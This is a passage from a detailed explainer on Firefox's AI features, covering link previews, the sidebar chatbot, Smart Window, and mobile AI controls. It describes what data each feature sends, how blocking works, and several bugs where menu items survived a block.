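### What leaves the computer

The article's text and the key points stay on the user's computer, but the request for the linked page goes straight to the site, with or without key points. This request reveals the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In *Architecting Consent for AI*, Quips (2026) criticised Mozilla for advertising the privacy of key points while ignoring this.

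Some readers objected that opening the link would give the site the same information. Quips agreed but said a preview could do better, pointing to the search engine Startpage, which can fetch a page without the site seeing who asked for it. The objection also doesn't apply to people who preview a link and then decide not to open it, because the preview has already contacted a site they would otherwise have avoided.

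A link preview reveals less to a site than a visit does, because the request carries no cookies that could link it to an account and the site's tracking scripts don't run. The site does see the user's IP address. Fetching pages through Mozilla's servers would hide the address but show Mozilla which links people preview, so neither approach is obviously better for everyone.

Another user in itskaren's thread warned that loading a page can have side effects, such as deleting something or using up one of a limited number of free articles. Loading the page without cookies prevents much of this, because the request isn't tied to the user's account. It may not help with links that contain a secret code, such as some unsubscribe links in emails, so it is safer not to preview those.

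Firefox adds a header named x-firefox-ai, a line of extra information, to its requests so that site owners can refuse previews. One site owner disliked having to add a check for a single browser and wanted a common standard.

Firefox also records usage statistics. In Mozilla's April code, these include how long the page took to fetch, whether it had a picture, and the length of its text to the nearest hundred characters, but not the page's address or text.

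### Versions, countries and memory

Mardak opened the request for the first part of the feature, *Initial entrypoint to detect preview reqeust and fetch content*. Mozilla added that part to Firefox 138 behind a preference that was off by default. Users could turn on previews in Firefox Labs, a settings page for experiments, and open one by pressing Shift and Alt while hovering over a link.

In mid-2025, Mozilla enrolled a small group of ordinary users in a test. Some of them got previews whenever they held Shift over a link, which interfered with selecting several emails at once and broke at least one web application. Mozilla dropped that shortcut and kept the long press, which caused far fewer accidental previews, according to Mozilla's data. It counted a preview as accidental if the user closed it within a couple of seconds.

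The wider rollout of link previews began with version 142 on 19 August 2025. According to Mozilla's *142.0 Firefox Release* (2025), it was limited to the American, Canadian, British and Australian English versions of Firefox, on computers with more than 3 GB of available memory. laustin, in *Try Link Previews in Firefox 142*, added that users had to be in one of those four countries. The feature was off by default in 142, and Mozilla turned it on remotely. laustin expected it to be on by default in 143, but PiunikaWeb reports that this happened in 146.

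The release notes apply the memory limit to link previews as a whole, including the card, while Mozilla's *Preview webpages in Firefox with link preview* applies it only to the optional AI. The second account makes more sense because the card doesn't need a model.

Mozilla employees said in 2025 that a global rollout was next. The April code no longer requires a list of permitted countries. It lists the countries where key points are unavailable and, separately, the supported menu languages. Firefox can also restrict key points to linked pages in certain languages. The first experiment allowed only English, but some testers changed the preference and found that the model could handle other languages.

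According to PiunikaWeb, Mozilla has said that most people who try link previews are still using them four weeks later. PiunikaWeb cites this as good news about the AI summaries, but the claim would also count people who use previews without AI, so it doesn't show how many opted in to key points.

### How good the key points are

News reports often put the main facts first, so the opening sentences can be enough. Opening sentences are least useful for clickbait, where the headline asks a question and the article delays the answer. In itskaren's thread, the user probablywrong, who otherwise liked link previews, complained that the key points covered only the introduction and sometimes copied its wording, with phrases such as "in this episode we examine".

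Testers reported other failures in 2025:

- On Wikipedia, the key points kept listing geographical coordinates, often in all three points.
- For itskaren's own announcement, the first key point was "I am Karen".
- For an article about a forthcoming film, the model invented a release date of October 2023, which had already passed.

The first two mistakes probably come from the choice of text given to the model. Coordinates and introductions tend to appear at the top of a page, and a small model is poor at filtering them out. The article didn't mention a release date at all, so giving the model more of the article wouldn't necessarily have prevented that mistake.

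Early reviewers disagreed about how accurate the key points were. OMG! Ubuntu's *Firefox Nightly Introduces Experimental Link Previews with AI Summary* (2025) called them "routinely wrong" and reported that the first took about ten seconds to appear. Chipp.in found that they usually gave a good overview. OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer tested the feature on their own articles, so they could notice errors that other readers would miss. That is a reason to take the harsher review seriously, since people use previews on pages they haven't read.

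Mozilla wrote that it chose the model after evaluating its performance, relevance and consistency, but its post includes no scores. It has explained more about Shake to Summarize, the iOS feature, for which it had several models summarise the same pages and asked GPT-4o to judge the results for qualities such as coherence and accuracy. There are no similar public results for key points, so the public evidence is mostly complaints and a few reviews, which can show what goes wrong but not how often.

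In summer 2025, a Mozilla employee wrote that the team was improving the model's output before offering the feature more widely. Almost a year after the feature was introduced, probablywrong said it hadn't changed at all, which was true of at least the model.

The card also had problems with screen readers. Mardak's *[meta] Link Previews*, a page where Mozilla tracks work on the feature, lists twelve faults from an accessibility review. For example, VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, didn't read out the alert that a preview had appeared, and the alert itself left out the key points.

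### Blocking key points also removes the card

Blocking the feature turns off two preferences, one of which, browser.ml.linkPreview.enabled, controls the whole preview card. Long presses no longer open previews, and Preview Link disappears from the right-click menu. The Block AI enhancements switch has the same effect. Mozilla's launch post lists the feature as "Link previews", which describes what is blocked better than the label in AI controls.

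There is a case for removing the preview card along with the AI. Quips considers the card little more than an advertisement for the AI and hoped the switch would remove it. But other users had asked for previews without AI, and a Mozilla employee told them in 2025 that the two were now independent. That is true in the ordinary settings but not in AI controls.

Someone who wants only the card should leave key points at Available and decline the invitation. This also works as an exception while the Block AI enhancements switch is on. The table, based on the April code and Mozilla's help page, compares the ways to turn features off.

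| Action | Card | Key points | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the key points section on the card | Works | Off until the user reopens the section | Stays |
| Uncheck "Allow AI to read the beginning of the page and generate key points" | Works | Off | Stays |
| Uncheck "Enable link previews" | Off | Off | Stays |
| Select Blocked in AI controls | Off | Off | Firefox deletes it |

Both checkboxes are in Settings > General > Browsing, which the gear icon on the card also opens. Mozilla still listed this location in April 2026, after adding AI controls. The Japanese edition of Mozilla's help page, *Firefox のリンクプレビューでウェブページをプレビューする*, also lists them under "Tabs and browsing", probably for versions with a newer settings layout.

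In the April code, setting key points to Available turns the link preview card on, even if the user had earlier unchecked "Enable link previews". Turning the Block AI enhancements switch on and then off has the same effect.

For people who joined the 2025 Labs experiment, the link preview card may remain the first time they block key points, though the key points themselves would stay off. The April code contains a step that turns link previews back on once for anyone Firefox still has recorded as a Labs participant, and blocking key points appears to trigger it. Unchecking "Enable link previews" afterwards should remove the card.

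## The sidebar chatbot

The sidebar chatbot is an outside company's chatbot that Firefox opens in a panel beside the page. That company's servers process whatever the user sends. Unlike the other four features, the sidebar chatbot has no on-device model.

Debian's *chat.js*, a copy of the panel's code from Firefox 149, shows that the panel loads the chatbot's own website, with a menu above it for switching to another chatbot. According to Mozilla's help page, the chatbot's provider collects the same information as it would if the user had opened the chatbot in an ordinary tab, including the user's IP address and, if they are logged in, their account. Firefox leaves sites opened in the panel out of its browsing history, unlike those opened in an ordinary tab.

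The chatbot gets text from the page next to it only if the user pastes it in or sends it with one of Firefox's commands. The assistant in Smart Window, by contrast, can work with open tabs if the user permits it.

### From selected text to the chatbot

Suppose a reader who has chosen Claude opens an article called "How heat pumps work" and gets stuck on one paragraph. The steps below come mainly from an August 2025 copy of Mozilla's chatbot code, which is about six months older than version 148.

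1. The reader selects the paragraph, and a small button with a sparkle icon appears near it. Pointing at the button opens a list of prompts, which are ready-made instructions for the chatbot. The same prompts are in the right-click menu, under Ask and the chatbot's name.
2. The reader chooses "Explain this".
3. Firefox writes a message that contains the page's title, the selected paragraph and the instruction.
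4. Firefox adds the message to the end of Claude's web address, after "q=", and loads that address in the panel.
5. Claude's website reads the message from the address, and the conversation continues there as it would in a tab.

Every message starts with a sentence of the form "I'm on page [title] with [text] selected", followed by the instruction. Firefox marks off the title and the text with tags. Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox* gives the wording of all four instructions, which the table paraphrases.

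| Prompt | What Firefox asks the chatbot to do |
|---|---|
| Summarize | Write a concise, accurate summary with headers and bulleted lists |
| Explain this | Explain the key concepts in simple words and give examples |
| Quiz me | Ask different types of question, waiting for an answer to each |
| Proofread | List the spelling and grammar corrections, then give the corrected text |

The standard message doesn't include the page's address, the rest of its text or anything from other tabs. People who write their own prompts in about:config can make Firefox include the address.

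If the reader hasn't chosen a provider yet, Firefox opens the panel, waits for them to choose one and then sends the message.

When the user clicks "Summarize page", Firefox extracts the readable text of the whole page and puts it in the message where the selection would go. It takes the text from the page as the user sees it, so one click can send the provider a private message or a bank statement from behind a login.

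### Why long text gets cut off

Websites accept addresses only up to a certain length, so Firefox limits how much text it sends. It starts with a maximum length for each provider, *M*, and leaves some room for the title, the instruction and special characters:

longest selection = 0.85 × M − 500

For ChatGPT, *M* was 9,350 characters in the August 2025 code, which allows a selection of about 7,400 characters, or roughly 1,200 English words. Firefox cuts off anything beyond that. If a selection is too long, Firefox warns the user first. If a page is too long, it shows a warning in the panel. A summary of a long article may therefore cover only its opening, much as key points do, even though the chatbot could handle far more text.

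The formula works poorly for some languages. Web addresses can't contain Cyrillic letters directly, so Firefox replaces each one with a six-character code. A Russian selection of 3,000 letters is well under ChatGPT's limit by Firefox's count, but takes up about 18,000 characters in the address, nearly twice the maximum. According to a comment in Mozilla's code, the estimate could account for this better, and messages over the limit cause server errors.

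Firefox sends Gemini the message in a header named X-Firefox-Gemini instead of in the web address. The header has room for about five times as much text as ChatGPT's address. It may also be slightly more private, because web servers often log the addresses people request. The connection is encrypted either way, so other people on the same network can't read the message.

### What Mozilla learns

Mozilla doesn't receive the conversations. When the feature was rolling out more widely, Jolie wrote in a Mozilla Connect post, *AI Chatbot, at your service*, that Firefox doesn't store them either and that users have to accept the provider's terms.

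Firefox records usage statistics, including the provider, the prompt and the number of characters in the selection. Mozilla's help page says that Firefox has no access to "any information about the webpages and selected text" that users send. This slightly overstates the case, since the length of a selection is information about it, but the length reveals very little.

### The providers, then and now

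When AI controls launched, Mozilla named five chatbots: Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Le Chat Mistral. Four of them remain. The table also gives the longest text selection for each chatbot under the August 2025 limits, rounded down to the nearest hundred characters.

| Chatbot | Company | Status since the launch of version 148 | Longest selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Still offered | 11,500 |
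| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Still offered | 7,400 |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Removed | 2,200 |
| Gemini | Google | Still offered | 37,700 |
| Le Chat Mistral | Mistral | Still offered, now called Mistral Vibe | 10,800 |

Copilot was the newest of the five chatbots. Mozilla added it in version 143, according to Mozilla's *Update AI Chatbot SUMO [Desktop V143]*. Less than a year later, Mardak wrote in *remove copilot from chatbot* that Copilot was ending its support for the sidebar on 18 August 2026. Mozilla removed Copilot remotely from version 143 and later, and then from the code in version 157. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, a post from 2 September 2026, lists only the other four.

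The settings page still named all five providers in its description of the chatbot, and Mozilla decided not to correct this in versions 154 to 156. Some users could therefore read that Copilot was available but not find it in the menu. The description in version 157 mentions "multiple providers" without naming any, so Mozilla won't have to rewrite it the next time one leaves.

An earlier example is HuggingChat, a chatbot from Hugging Face that was also once on the list. In *update chatbot article for copilot and mistral*, Mardak recalls an earlier note in Mozilla's help that it had closed.

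Mistral has renamed Le Chat to Vibe, but little changes for existing users. Mistral's *Le Chat is now Vibe* says the web address and login stay the same, and Firefox stores the user's chosen provider as an address. Mozilla's September post still used the old name.

Mozilla shows the same providers in every country, even where some of them don't operate, because their availability changes often.

### Choosing a provider

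In its September post, Mozilla presents the choice of providers as an advantage over browsers built around a single chatbot. It also says users can review each provider's policies before using it, but the selection screen in the Firefox 149 code doesn't quite work that way.

As soon as a user clicks a provider on that screen, Firefox loads the provider's website in the panel, before the user clicks Continue. The links to the provider's terms and privacy policy appear only after the user clicks the provider, so someone who clicks all four to compare their policies contacts all four companies. Each company receives the user's IP address and any cookies it set earlier, but no page text at this stage. Mozilla's help page links to the same policies, so users can read them there before clicking a provider.

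### Using a model on one's own computer

Firefox can also open a chatbot that runs on the user's own computer. The option is called localhost, the name computers use for themselves on a network, and Firefox normally hides it. To use it, a person needs to:

1. install and start a separate program that runs a language model and provides a chat page for it
2. set browser.ml.chat.hideLocalhost to false in about:config
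3. choose localhost from the list of providers

The prompts then work as usual, but Firefox sends the text to the program on the same computer. If that program runs the model locally, the text stays on the computer, as it does with Firefox's on-device features. The program has to accept messages in Firefox's format, or the chat page may open without the prompt.

Firefox doesn't supply, update or check this model. Blocking the chatbot therefore won't delete the model or stop the program.

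Users can also set browser.ml.chat.provider to any other chatbot's address. In the April 2026 code, which is newer than version 148, the settings page adds that address to the menu, and Firefox records the provider only as "custom" in its usage statistics.

Organisations can do something similar for all their staff with an enterprise policy described in Mozilla's *AIChatbot*. It has been available since version 149, but only in Firefox Enterprise, not in the ordinary version or the extended support release. An administrator can use it to:

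- remove providers from the list
- add the organisation's own chatbot and make it the default
- turn off the prompts and the button that appears beside selected text

Mozilla's example adds LibreChat, a chat program that organisations can run on their own servers, and removes all other providers. Firefox switches anyone who had chosen a removed provider to LibreChat. This keeps the chat page inside the organisation, but LibreChat may still send messages to an outside company's model.

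According to Mozilla's compatibility table, Mistral's old name in the policy stopped working in version 155, and the new name didn't work until version 161. In between, administrators who wanted to remove only Mistral's chatbot apparently had no working name for it.

The AIChatbot policy controls which chatbots appear. To turn the feature off completely, Mozilla directs administrators to the separate AIControls policy.

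### The chatbot setting

In the April code, choosing a provider from the chatbot's menu in AI controls turns the chatbot on and saves that provider. Choosing Available should clear the saved provider, because otherwise the menu would keep showing its name.

A provider that Mozilla has removed stays in the menu for anyone already using it. Someone who chose Copilot before August 2026 could therefore still see it selected, but couldn't choose it again after switching to another provider. Mardak raised the possibility of suggesting Smart Window to these users but noted that it isn't available everywhere.

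Blocking the chatbot closes the panel if it is open and removes the chatbot from the sidebar's tools. It also removes the button beside selected text and the chatbot items in the right-click menus for pages and tabs.

People who only want to hide the button can choose Hide chatbot shortcut from its list of prompts. To remove the chatbot itself, they can uncheck AI chatbot in the sidebar's settings. In the August 2025 code, unchecking it also removes the button and the page and tab menu items if the user has the newer sidebar. In November 2026, Mozilla still recommended this checkbox on its help page as the way to remove the chatbot from Firefox.

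### Two menu items that survived

The chatbot is harder to hide than the other features because it has more entry points, and no single preference controls them all. The table shows what each entry point required in the August 2025 code.

| Entry point | What had to be on |
|---|---|
| Sidebar panel | browser.ml.chat.enabled |
| Button beside selected text | browser.ml.chat.enabled and browser.ml.chat.shortcuts, with a provider chosen |
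| Right-click menu on a page | Either browser.ml.chat.enabled with a provider chosen, or browser.ml.chat.page with a provider chosen or browser.ml.chat.menu on |
| Right-click menu on a tab | browser.ml.chat.page, with a provider chosen or browser.ml.chat.menu on |

The page menu causes the most trouble because it can appear in two ways. Mozilla deliberately let it appear for people who had never chosen a chatbot, with an item for choosing one.

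In Bug 1995119, *“Ask an AI Chatbot” context menu is not hidden*, EpicTux123 described turning off browser.ml.chat.enabled, browser.ml.enable and extensions.ml.enabled in Firefox 144. "Ask an AI Chatbot" still appeared in the page's right-click menu, though it hadn't in version 143. EpicTux123 reasonably expected turning off these preferences to disable all of Firefox's AI.

They didn't because, as the table shows, the item appears whenever browser.ml.chat.page and browser.ml.chat.menu are both on, whatever the three preferences are set to. Mozilla had probably turned on browser.ml.chat.page for more people around version 144, which would explain why the item was new. Mozilla's bug tracker still listed the report as unconfirmed about two months after it was filed.

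An earlier user, tschuster, reported a similar problem in *Unclear how to disable GenAI / "Ask" context menu*. The right-click menu showed "Ask Le Chat Mistral" even though tschuster believed the AI features were off. Searching the settings for "AI" didn't help, and the option to remove the item was in a sidebar that tschuster didn't use. Mozilla fixed this in version 137.

By August 2025 the right-click menu had an item for removing the chatbot, but some people would have needed to click it twice. The first click cleared the chosen provider, which could leave the general "Ask an AI Chatbot" item in the menu. The second click turned off browser.ml.chat.menu and removed that item too.

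AI controls were supposed to end this sort of hunt, but the first version of the block missed browser.ml.chat.page. This left a menu item in place, which Mardak reported as Bug 2013431 less than a month before the release of version 148.

Mardak's fix made the block turn off both this preference and browser.ml.chat.enabled, so every condition in the table fails. Mozilla wrote the fix for version 149 and copied it, with new automated tests, into the tenth beta of version 148. Without it, the released switch would have left an AI item in one of the browser's most used menus.

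In the April code, the settings page still doesn't monitor the chatbot preference browser.ml.chat.page. If someone turns that preference back on in about:config after blocking the chatbot, the menu item could return while the settings page still shows Blocked.

### The same chatbots as websites

AI controls don't cover websites, so anyone can still open Claude or ChatGPT in a tab even when the sidebar chatbot is blocked. A parent or school that wants to keep children away from chatbots needs a tool that blocks websites.

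If someone keeps using the same chatbot in a tab, blocking the panel barely changes what the provider learns. Losing Firefox's shortcuts for sending page text makes it harder to send something by accident, but they can still copy page text and paste it into the chatbot.

Old conversations stay with the provider because Firefox can't delete what a user has already sent to another company. Some providers let users delete their conversations, but only on the provider's site.

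## Smart Window and other features added after Firefox 148

Mozilla promised that the Block AI enhancements switch would also block AI features it hadn't released yet. Mozilla has added several since version 148, and the switch seems to cover every one that it lists as an AI feature of the desktop browser. Most of the evidence comes from Mozilla's own help pages and source code. Nobody seems to have turned the switch on in February and published what changed with each later update.

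| Desktop feature | When it arrived | Setting in AI controls from the start? | Does an earlier block apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Window | Version 150, as a beta | Yes | Yes, according to Mozilla |
| On-device speech recognition | Listed by November 2026, with no version given | Probably | It should, but this is unconfirmed |
| Custom widgets | Version 162 | Apparently | It should, but this is unconfirmed |
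| News crossword | July 2026 | None listed | Unclear |

### What the Smart Window assistant can read

Smart Window is a Firefox window with a built-in AI assistant. Mozilla first called it AI Window, and Windows Report's *Firefox’s Smart Window brings memory, models, and a dedicated AI workspace* described an early version in Nightly. Users can open a new Smart Window or convert an ordinary window without losing its tabs. They need a Mozilla account, and under Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* they must be at least 18.

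The assistant can summarise a page, compare headphones in several tabs, or find the hotels somebody looked at last week. According to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, it can read:

- the page the user is viewing
- other tabs the user adds to a question, by typing @ or clicking a plus button
- browsing history the user asks about, from both Smart Windows and ordinary ones

It can't read private windows, passwords, payment information, unread emails or files on the computer.

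In the sidebar, Smart Window's assistant uses the current page automatically, and the sidebar opens by itself unless the user changes a setting. Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that Smart Window "uses only the context you share with it", which suggests that sharing takes more action from the user than it does. If someone asks an unrelated question with a bank statement on the screen, Firefox may send the statement too. The same presumably applies to an email the user has opened.

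Firefox can also create memories, which are pieces of information about the user that the assistant uses to personalise its answers. Memories are optional and can draw on browsing in ordinary windows as well as chats with the assistant.

Turning off the two settings that create memories doesn't stop the assistant from using the ones it already has. A tester reported this as a bug, but Mozilla closed the report because it had designed the feature that way. To stop the assistant from using existing memories, users have to delete them or turn them off with a separate button.

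### Where the questions go

With the sidebar chatbot, users deal directly with the company that provides it. In Smart Window, Firefox sends the question and any page text it needs to Mozilla's servers, which forward them to the company running the model. That company receives the request from Mozilla, so it doesn't see the user's IP address, but it does see any name or address included in the question.

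Mozilla says that neither it nor the model companies store the chats, and that nobody trains the models on them. Firefox keeps chats and memories on the user's computer, but Mozilla's servers create the memories, so Firefox first has to send those servers information about recent browsing.

Users can choose which model answers them. Mozilla planned three ready-made choices and an option to enter the address of another model. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, requests to a model added this way don't pass through Mozilla's servers. The April code accepts only an encrypted web address or one on the user's own computer. A person who runs a model locally can keep most questions on their computer, although web searches are still sent over the internet.

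A few parts of Smart Window use on-device models and need at least 4 GB of available memory. On computers with less, the assistant doesn't use memories and may be worse at searching browsing history.

### How the assistant searches the web with Exa

A language model can't know about anything that happened after its training unless somebody gives it the text. Since 17 August 2026, Smart Window has got this text from Exa, a company that runs a search engine for AI systems. The process, which Exa (2026) and Mozilla both describe, goes roughly like this:

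1. The user asks about something recent or specific that the open pages don't cover.
2. Firefox sends a search to Exa.
3. Exa finds and ranks pages from an index of 100 billion documents, then extracts the most relevant passages.
4. The assistant uses the passages to write an answer, with links to the sources.

Mozilla can restrict a search to certain websites or to recent pages. For example, it can limit the results for a question about Firefox to its own help pages.

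Exa says it keeps none of the search data, and Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* also mentions a commitment not to retain data. Users have to take this on trust, but they can check the answers using the links shown beside them.

### Who can use Smart Window

Mozilla began gradually offering Smart Window to users in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150, and named version 155 as the first to offer it in France. The day after releasing version 155, Mozilla still described the feature as available only in English in the United States and Canada, so French users may have had to wait a little. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) reported on 24 September that Smart Window was still in beta.

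Since version 151.0.2, people who have set up Smart Window can make it their default window. If they later block it, Firefox goes back to opening ordinary windows.

### How Smart Window entered AI controls

Mozilla started work on Smart Window's settings before it released AI controls. The Tor Project, which builds its browser from Firefox's code, checks Mozilla's changes for problems. Its *Review Mozilla 2006250* concerns a Smart Window section for the AI settings and notes a new panel in version 148 that was still broken.

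The section at first had its own preference, which Mozilla removed in version 149 (*remove separate smartwindow.preferences.enabled pref*). The change made the section appear wherever Firefox offers Smart Window. By March 2026, Mozilla had an automated test that checks for the menu and a "new" badge beside it. The setting was therefore in place before the first beta users got the feature in version 150.

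In the April code, the Smart Window menu offers Available and Blocked until the user agrees to the terms, and then Enabled replaces Available. Someone who tries Smart Window and dislikes it can't switch the menu back to Available and has to block the feature instead.

When a user blocks Smart Window from its own menu, Firefox asks for confirmation if they have saved chats or memories, and the wording of the message depends on which of the two they have. Users who want their chats and memories gone can delete them before blocking the feature rather than rely on the block to remove them.

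The April version of the switch's confirmation dialog also lists Smart Window. The list is the same for everyone, so a user in Germany would have read that the switch blocks Smart Window but found no menu for it on the settings page. The block should already be in place when Mozilla brings Smart Window to Germany.

People who turned the switch on in February may have done so before Smart Window was on Firefox's list of features. If so, they rely on the rule that the switch also blocks features added later. According to Mozilla's help page, Smart Window "will already be blocked" for anyone who has turned the switch on, and the April code for the settings page is consistent with this. If the rule failed, these users would see an unwanted menu item, but the assistant couldn't do anything until they signed in and accepted the terms.

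The newer features should also be easier to block completely, because Mozilla lists only an AI controls preference for each of Smart Window, speech recognition and custom widgets. The chatbot also had an older preference for its menu item, which a block missed.

### New abilities in a feature the user has allowed

Mozilla's promise about future features applies to whole features, so if someone leaves the switch on but makes an exception for Smart Window, the exception also covers anything Mozilla later adds to it. Mozilla added the Exa searches this way. According to Mozilla's help page, the assistant searches the web automatically and users don't need to turn anything on.

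Larger changes may follow. The same help page lists filling out forms and acting independently among the things the assistant can't do. But Mozilla's *See what's next for Firefox*, a list of planned features updated on 7 October 2026, includes filling in forms on request and watching a page for changes. Both entries link to a way to try the feature in Smart Window, and neither feature is listed separately in Mozilla's November list of AI controls. A user who allowed an assistant that only reads pages could later have one that also fills in forms, though only when asked.

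Smart Window also overlaps with features that have their own menus. Mendes (2026) reported on the August additions in *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more*. A copy of the code from that month includes a "Group my tabs" button, which needs at least four suitable tabs and uses on-device models to sort them into groups of two or more. It times out after eight seconds.

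The button is still off by default in that copy. It depends on a Smart Window preference, so blocking only tab group suggestions may not remove it. Blocking key points also doesn't stop the assistant from summarising pages. People who choose features one by one need to block Smart Window too if they want to remove AI summaries or AI tab grouping completely.

### On-device speech recognition

Speech recognition turns spoken words into text, and Mozilla's version uses an on-device model. Mozilla's *Implement on-device Web Speech Recognition* tracks work to let websites use it, for example to accept dictation. The setting in AI controls probably covers this use, and perhaps also planned features such as captions for videos and podcasts.

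It's unclear exactly when the feature arrived. The browser-support reference Can I use, in *Speech Recognition API*, lists speech recognition for websites as off by default in Firefox up to version 152. eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* (2 September 2026) counted six features that administrators could block, and speech recognition wasn't among them. In October, Mozilla still listed on-device transcription as upcoming. By November, Mozilla's page for administrators included the setting but gave no version number.

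The setting therefore seems to have been ready no later than the feature. An earlier block should apply to speech recognition under the inheritance rule, but Mozilla has confirmed this for Smart Window and not for speech recognition specifically.

Someone who dislikes AI but dictates because typing is painful would have to exempt this feature from the block, much as others do with translation.

### Custom widgets

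Mozilla's Widget Studio uses AI to create custom widgets (small panels, such as those on Firefox's new tab page), presumably from a description the user types. Users first have to opt in through Firefox Labs.

Mozilla says administrators can block custom widgets starting in version 162. That version probably also introduces the widgets, so they would have a setting from their first release. Version 154 is dated 18 August in Mozilla's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026), and version 155 followed two weeks later. At that pace, version 162 would come out around 8 December 2026. Until then, only users of test versions can check whether a block set earlier hides custom widgets.

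A failure would again do little harm, since anyone who hasn't joined the Firefox Labs experiment can't use custom widgets. The preference is called browser.ai.control.generatedWidgets, so searching about:config for "customWidgets" won't find it.

### A crossword that may fall outside the controls

A crossword is the most likely example of an AI feature that Mozilla released outside the controls. Sneddon (2026) reported in July, in *Firefox's new tab page adds AI-powered daily crossword widget*, that Mozilla was adding a puzzle powered by Particle, an AI news reader. The clues come from news stories that Particle has already processed, according to TechSpot's *Firefox is adding an AI-powered daily crossword*.

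Mozilla's November list has no setting for the crossword, and the custom widgets setting covers only widgets that users create in Widget Studio. It isn't clear whether the switch hides the crossword some other way. It may not, because Particle's AI runs before the puzzle reaches Firefox, and Mozilla leaves features controlled by other companies out of AI controls.

That limit is defensible, because a browser can't check how every article or puzzle on the web was made. But Mozilla chose to put this AI-powered crossword on its own new tab page, and a user told that the switch blocks future AI features could fairly regard it as one of them.

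### Whether updates have undone a block

There seem to be no clear reports of a Firefox update turning the switch off or unblocking a feature that a user had blocked in AI controls. The known faults were a leftover chatbot menu item, which Mozilla fixed before releasing version 148, and a tab group preference that came back at every restart, which a user had changed in about:config rather than in AI controls.

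The lack of reports is mildly reassuring. Many people who use the switch dislike AI enough to complain loudly if a button reappeared, so a widespread failure of that kind would probably be known by now. Users would be much more likely to miss a model that Firefox downloaded without showing anything on screen.

### AI controls on Android and iOS

Mozilla turned on the Android controls in Nightly while developing version 151, according to its *Move AI Controls into Nightly*. It released the controls for Android and iOS on 19 May 2026, about three months after the desktop version. On both systems, the Block AI enhancements switch is in Settings, under AI Controls. On Android, each feature is either Available or Blocked, with no Enabled setting.

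The table compares the features that Mozilla lists for each system, including later additions.

| Purpose | Desktop | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating pages | Page translation | Translations, in some regions | Translations, in some regions |
| Summarising pages | Key points, Smart Window | Shake to Summarize | Shake to Summarize |
| Using speech | On-device speech recognition | Voice search | Quick Answers |
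| Chatting with an assistant | Sidebar chatbot, Smart Window | None listed | None listed |
| Other AI features | Image descriptions in PDFs, tab group suggestions, custom widgets | AI notifications and experiments | None listed |

Shake to Summarize lets the user shake the phone to get a summary of the page. On an iPhone 15 Pro or later with iOS 26 or newer, Firefox uses Apple Intelligence, Apple's own AI system. On other supported devices, it uses Mozilla-hosted services running the Mistral Small 3.1 model, according to eWeek. Blocking summaries therefore matters more for privacy on an older iPhone, where the page's text leaves the phone, than on desktop, where Firefox generates key points on the device.

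The Android list also includes features that many people might not think of as AI, such as voice search. Blocking it stops users from speaking a search into the search bar. Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for Android* says that blocking AI also removes users from AI-related experiments, but only after they restart the app.

On the same page, Mozilla promises that the Android switch will also block future AI features. Shake to Summarize may have been an early test of that promise, because Mozilla named only translations and voice search for Android in its May announcement, while eWeek's September list also included Shake to Summarize.

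Quick Answers is a newer feature on iOS. The user opens a new tab, holds down the voice button and asks a question, such as what "mellifluous" means. Apple's speech recognition turns the question into text on the phone, and Firefox sends only the text to a server. Exa's search also supplies these answers, and the company dates its part in the feature to 17 August 2026.

Mozilla's *Quick Answers* announced the feature to English-speaking users in the United States and told them they could turn it off in AI Controls. The feature therefore had a setting from the start, although Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for iOS* lists only page summaries and translations.

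It is less clear whether Quick Answers stayed hidden from iPhone users who had already turned on the switch. In the May announcement, Mozilla wrote that as Firefox adds features, "you can come back to your settings and choose what works for you". iPhone users who want no AI should probably check their settings after an update, at least until Mozilla is as explicit about iOS as about Android.

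## AI pop-ups, default settings and how many people blocked AI

About a week before Mozilla released Firefox 148, a user on Mozilla's support forum complained about a pop-up inviting them to try AI features. The user had already turned the AI features off, and the pop-up's only options were "yes" and "maybe later". In the reply chosen as the solution, someone apparently from Mozilla told the user to wait for the Block AI enhancements switch.

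Firefox shows promotional pop-ups like this one unprompted. Other invitations appear only when someone does something related, such as grouping tabs. The table gives an example for each original feature that has one.

| Feature | What Firefox shows while the feature is Available | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Page translation | A panel that offers to translate the page | The user opens a page in a foreign language |
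| Tab group suggestions | An invitation to turn on the suggestions | The user groups tabs |
| Key points in link previews | An invitation to turn on key points | The user opens a link preview |
| Sidebar chatbot | A menu item, "Ask an AI Chatbot" | The user right-clicks a page |

Image descriptions in PDFs seem to have no pop-up of their own, only an option in the alt text editor. The tab group invitation is older than AI controls. vbaungally switched it on for testers of version 139 in *Turn on Smart Tab Grouping Optin UI in Nightly*.

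Blocking one of these features removes the invitation to use it. A pop-up about AI in general, like the one on the support forum, isn't tied to one feature, so people probably need the Block AI enhancements switch to stop it. Somebody who blocks all five features individually but leaves the switch off might still see it.

In Mozilla's podcast interview *Ajit Varma on Firefox's new AI controls*, Varma said people could use the switch to turn off "all notifications about AI features". Fishman, another Mozilla employee, told Techlore that it also covers marketing messages about those features.

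A block triggers at least one message, a notice with an Unblock button that the developer nordzilla added to Firefox's translation page. People see it only if they open that page, so it is hardly advertising.

### How Firefox decides whether to show a pop-up

Mozilla's *Messaging System* describes Firefox's built-in system for showing messages to selected users. A message has a trigger, such as opening a new tab, and a condition that must be true before Firefox shows it. It can also have a limit on how often it appears.

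One example in Mozilla's April 2026 code (later than version 148) promotes profiles, which let people keep separate sets of bookmarks and settings. Firefox shows it at most once a week and three times in total. It appears only when the user has opened a new tab, hasn't set up extra profiles, and has no other notification on the screen.

Mozilla's *Targeting attributes* lists the facts a condition can use, including the user's country, the computer's memory and the number of saved bookmarks. The June 2026 copy has no entry for AI controls, but one isn't strictly necessary because a condition can also read a preference by name. Firefox's introductory tour of the PDF viewer does this to check whether the user has finished the tour.

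Mozilla's developer documentation also describes a promotional message inside the chatbot panel. In Mozilla's example, one of its buttons starts the sign-in for Smart Window. The condition has two parts:

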